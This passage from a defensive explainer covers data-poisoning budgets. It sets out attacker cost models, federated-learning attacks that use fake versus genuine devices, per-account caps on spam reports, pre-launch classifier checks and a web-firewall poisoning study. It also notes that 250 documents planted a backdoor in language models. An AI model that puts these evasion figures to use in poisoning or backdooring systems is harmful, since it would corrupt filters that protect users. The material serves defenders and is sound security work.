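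Here G is what the attack earns if it works, d is the chance that the victim finds and removes the poison, c is the cost of delivering one example, and F is the one-off cost of designing the attack. Once the damage curve flattens, more poison raises the cost and the risk of detection but hardly raises the gain. Kirci and Gursoy likewise warn that larger budgets make it more likely that someone inspecting the data will spot the poison.

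*Pick Your Poison* gives one estimate of F, about 76 hours on a graphics processor to optimise the choice of examples for one small benchmark.

The cost per example can vary a hundredfold for the same percentage. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares attackers on an image classifier trained across 1,000 devices. It assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 but only one in 100 has the right application and real data. An attacker who needs genuine participants therefore pays $100 for each, while one who needs only fake participants pays $1. A third attacker hijacks one genuine participant and uses its data to make the fake ones more convincing.

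| Attacker's devices | Share of all devices | Cost | Classifier's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 112 fake | 10% | $112 | 49% |
| 100 genuine | 10% | $10,000 | 33% |
| 251 fake | 20% | $251 | 33% |
| 1 genuine, 249 fake | 20% | $250 | 13% |
| 200 genuine | 20% | $20,000 | 11% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The 251 fake devices did as much damage as 100 genuine ones for a fortieth of the price, so a defender who considered only the percentage would misjudge which attack was more likely. These attackers could directly alter the updates sent to the server, which is more powerful than poisoning data, so the accuracy figures don't apply to spam filters.

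### Capping what each account contributes

A defender can lower the attacker's budget by limiting how many examples each account may add. If an attacker has h accounts and each may contribute at most k examples to n clean ones, then

α ≤ hk / (n + hk).

If an attacker with 300 accounts added to the 76,577 spam reports in *SpamDam*, a cap of one message per account would limit the attacker to 0.4% of the total, and a cap of 13 to 4.8%.

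The cap also removes genuine data. Those reports came from 60,941 accounts, so a cap of one report per account would discard about a fifth of the reports and raise the attacker's limit from 0.4% to 0.5%. A looser cap keeps more genuine data but gives each hostile account more influence.

Alternatively, Bursztein suggests giving each further example from the same account less weight. If the weights were 1, ½, ¼ and so on, no account could count for more than two full examples.

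Neither method works well when accounts are cheap. With a cap of one, reaching 5% of the 76,577 reports takes about 4,030 accounts, which cost $4,030 at $1 each or $403 at 10 cents each. Bursztein says the industry's widespread use of rate limits, which restrict how often an account or internet address can act, helped create a black market in accounts and addresses. A cap therefore works best alongside a measure that makes new accounts expensive, such as ignoring reports from accounts below a certain age.

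A low percentage of poisoned data may still contain a dangerous number of examples. Three hundred accounts, each capped at one document, could supply 300 documents, more than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor in language models. A cap on the number of messages also doesn't limit their length, and the dictionary attack on SpamBayes relied on long messages.

### Checking a new filter before launch

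Bursztein, writing about Google's experience with false "not spam" reports, recommends two further measures:

- **Compare the new classifier with the previous one.** The defender can run both on the same traffic without acting on the new one's verdicts, try the new one on a fraction of users, or test it on past data. A large change in verdicts is a reason to investigate.
- **Keep a "golden dataset".** This is a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before launch.

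He doesn't report how much either measure helped. Comparing successive versions should reveal a sudden attack, but a boiling-frog attack might change too little between versions to stand out. A fixed test set suits that case better because it measures the total change since the defender chose it.

The size of the test set limits which attacks it can detect. If poison makes a filter block 1% of legitimate mail that it used to accept, a random sample of 300 legitimate emails has a 95% chance of including at least one newly blocked email. The test would almost certainly miss a focused attack on a single future email, as Reject On Negative Impact often did, or a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test set.

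### Filtering live traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests on their way to a website. Some firewalls learn from live traffic what each form field normally contains and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) tests the effect of including malicious requests that have already got past the existing firewall in that traffic. The learner treats all the traffic as legitimate, so the attacker can poison only the legitimate class.

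On the username field of a practice application, with 990 clean requests and ten test attacks, the results without filtering were:

| Budget (α) | Approximate number of poisoned requests | Test attacks admitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 110 | 100% |

*WAPP* classes the learned policy as "Degraded" at 0.2% poison and "Broken" at 0.5%. Testing only the usual range of 1% to 10% would show only complete failure and miss that about two poisoned requests are enough to start the damage. A comment field was already broken without poison, because ordinary comments and attacks use much of the same punctuation.

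The proposed defence uses up to seven checks to filter the traffic before learning from it. For instance, it drops requests that the existing firewall has flagged and requires evidence from at least 50 internet addresses over at least 12 hours. Another check, the frequency floor, allows a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it.

In a test with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests (a budget of 9.7%), all seven checks together cut the share of attacks admitted from 35% to 9%. The share of learned rules that let in at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. *WAPP* combines the two measures into a resilience score, which rose from 53% to 90%. An older method of profiling web requests scored 62%.

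Removing the frequency floor lowered the score to 77%, while removing any other single check did not lower it. A cap of 30 requests per address made no difference, but this may only be because few addresses in the test exceeded it. An attacker can also get around address-based limits by using many addresses. In another experiment, the attacker spread the poison over 60 addresses for more than 12 hours, which satisfied both requirements, and only the frequency floor stopped the attack.

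The floor also implies an assumption about the budget. Suppose a share p of clean values contains a certain character, and every poisoned value contains it. The character passes a floor f once the poisoned share of that field's values reaches

(f − p) / (1 − p).

If legitimate users never type the character, this is f. A 90% floor therefore protects against an attacker who writes almost 90% of the values in a field, which is far more than most attackers could write.

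That protection also blocks legitimate input. With the default filter, which leaves the cap off, the policy admitted none of the test attacks at budgets up to 10%, but it blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and all 15 legitimate comments. In a separate test without poison, lowering the floor from 90% to 10% cut the number of blocked legitimate usernames from 28 of 43 to none, and the policy still stopped all 13 attacks. According to the formula, however, an attacker would then need only about 10% of the field's values to get a new character accepted.

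### Setting a budget

A defender can work out a budget for a particular system in five steps:

1. **Name the input channel.** Establish who can send data through it and whether they can only add examples or also replace them. For models that a stranger has fine-tuned, Das and colleagues argue that defences must also hold up at high budgets.
2. **List the labels it can carry.** Incoming mail may reach only the spam class, while a public service with a "not spam" button exposes both. Calculate the poisoned share of each exposed class as well as of the whole set.
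3. **Estimate the cost per example.** Include accounts, the design of the attack and the risk of detection. If an attack is worth $1,000 and each example costs 50 cents, the attacker can't profit from sending more than 2,000.
4. **Apply the caps.** Multiply the number of accounts the attacker could obtain by the limit per account, and count everything that will remain in the training set. Use this figure if it is lower than the one from step 3.
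5. **Write down both the count and the percentage.** Three hundred accounts with a cap of 13 can supply 3,900 messages, or 4.8% of a set with 76,577 clean ones. With ten times as much clean data, the count stays the same and the percentage falls to 0.5%. Test budgets well below and well above the estimate, and plot the damage at each.
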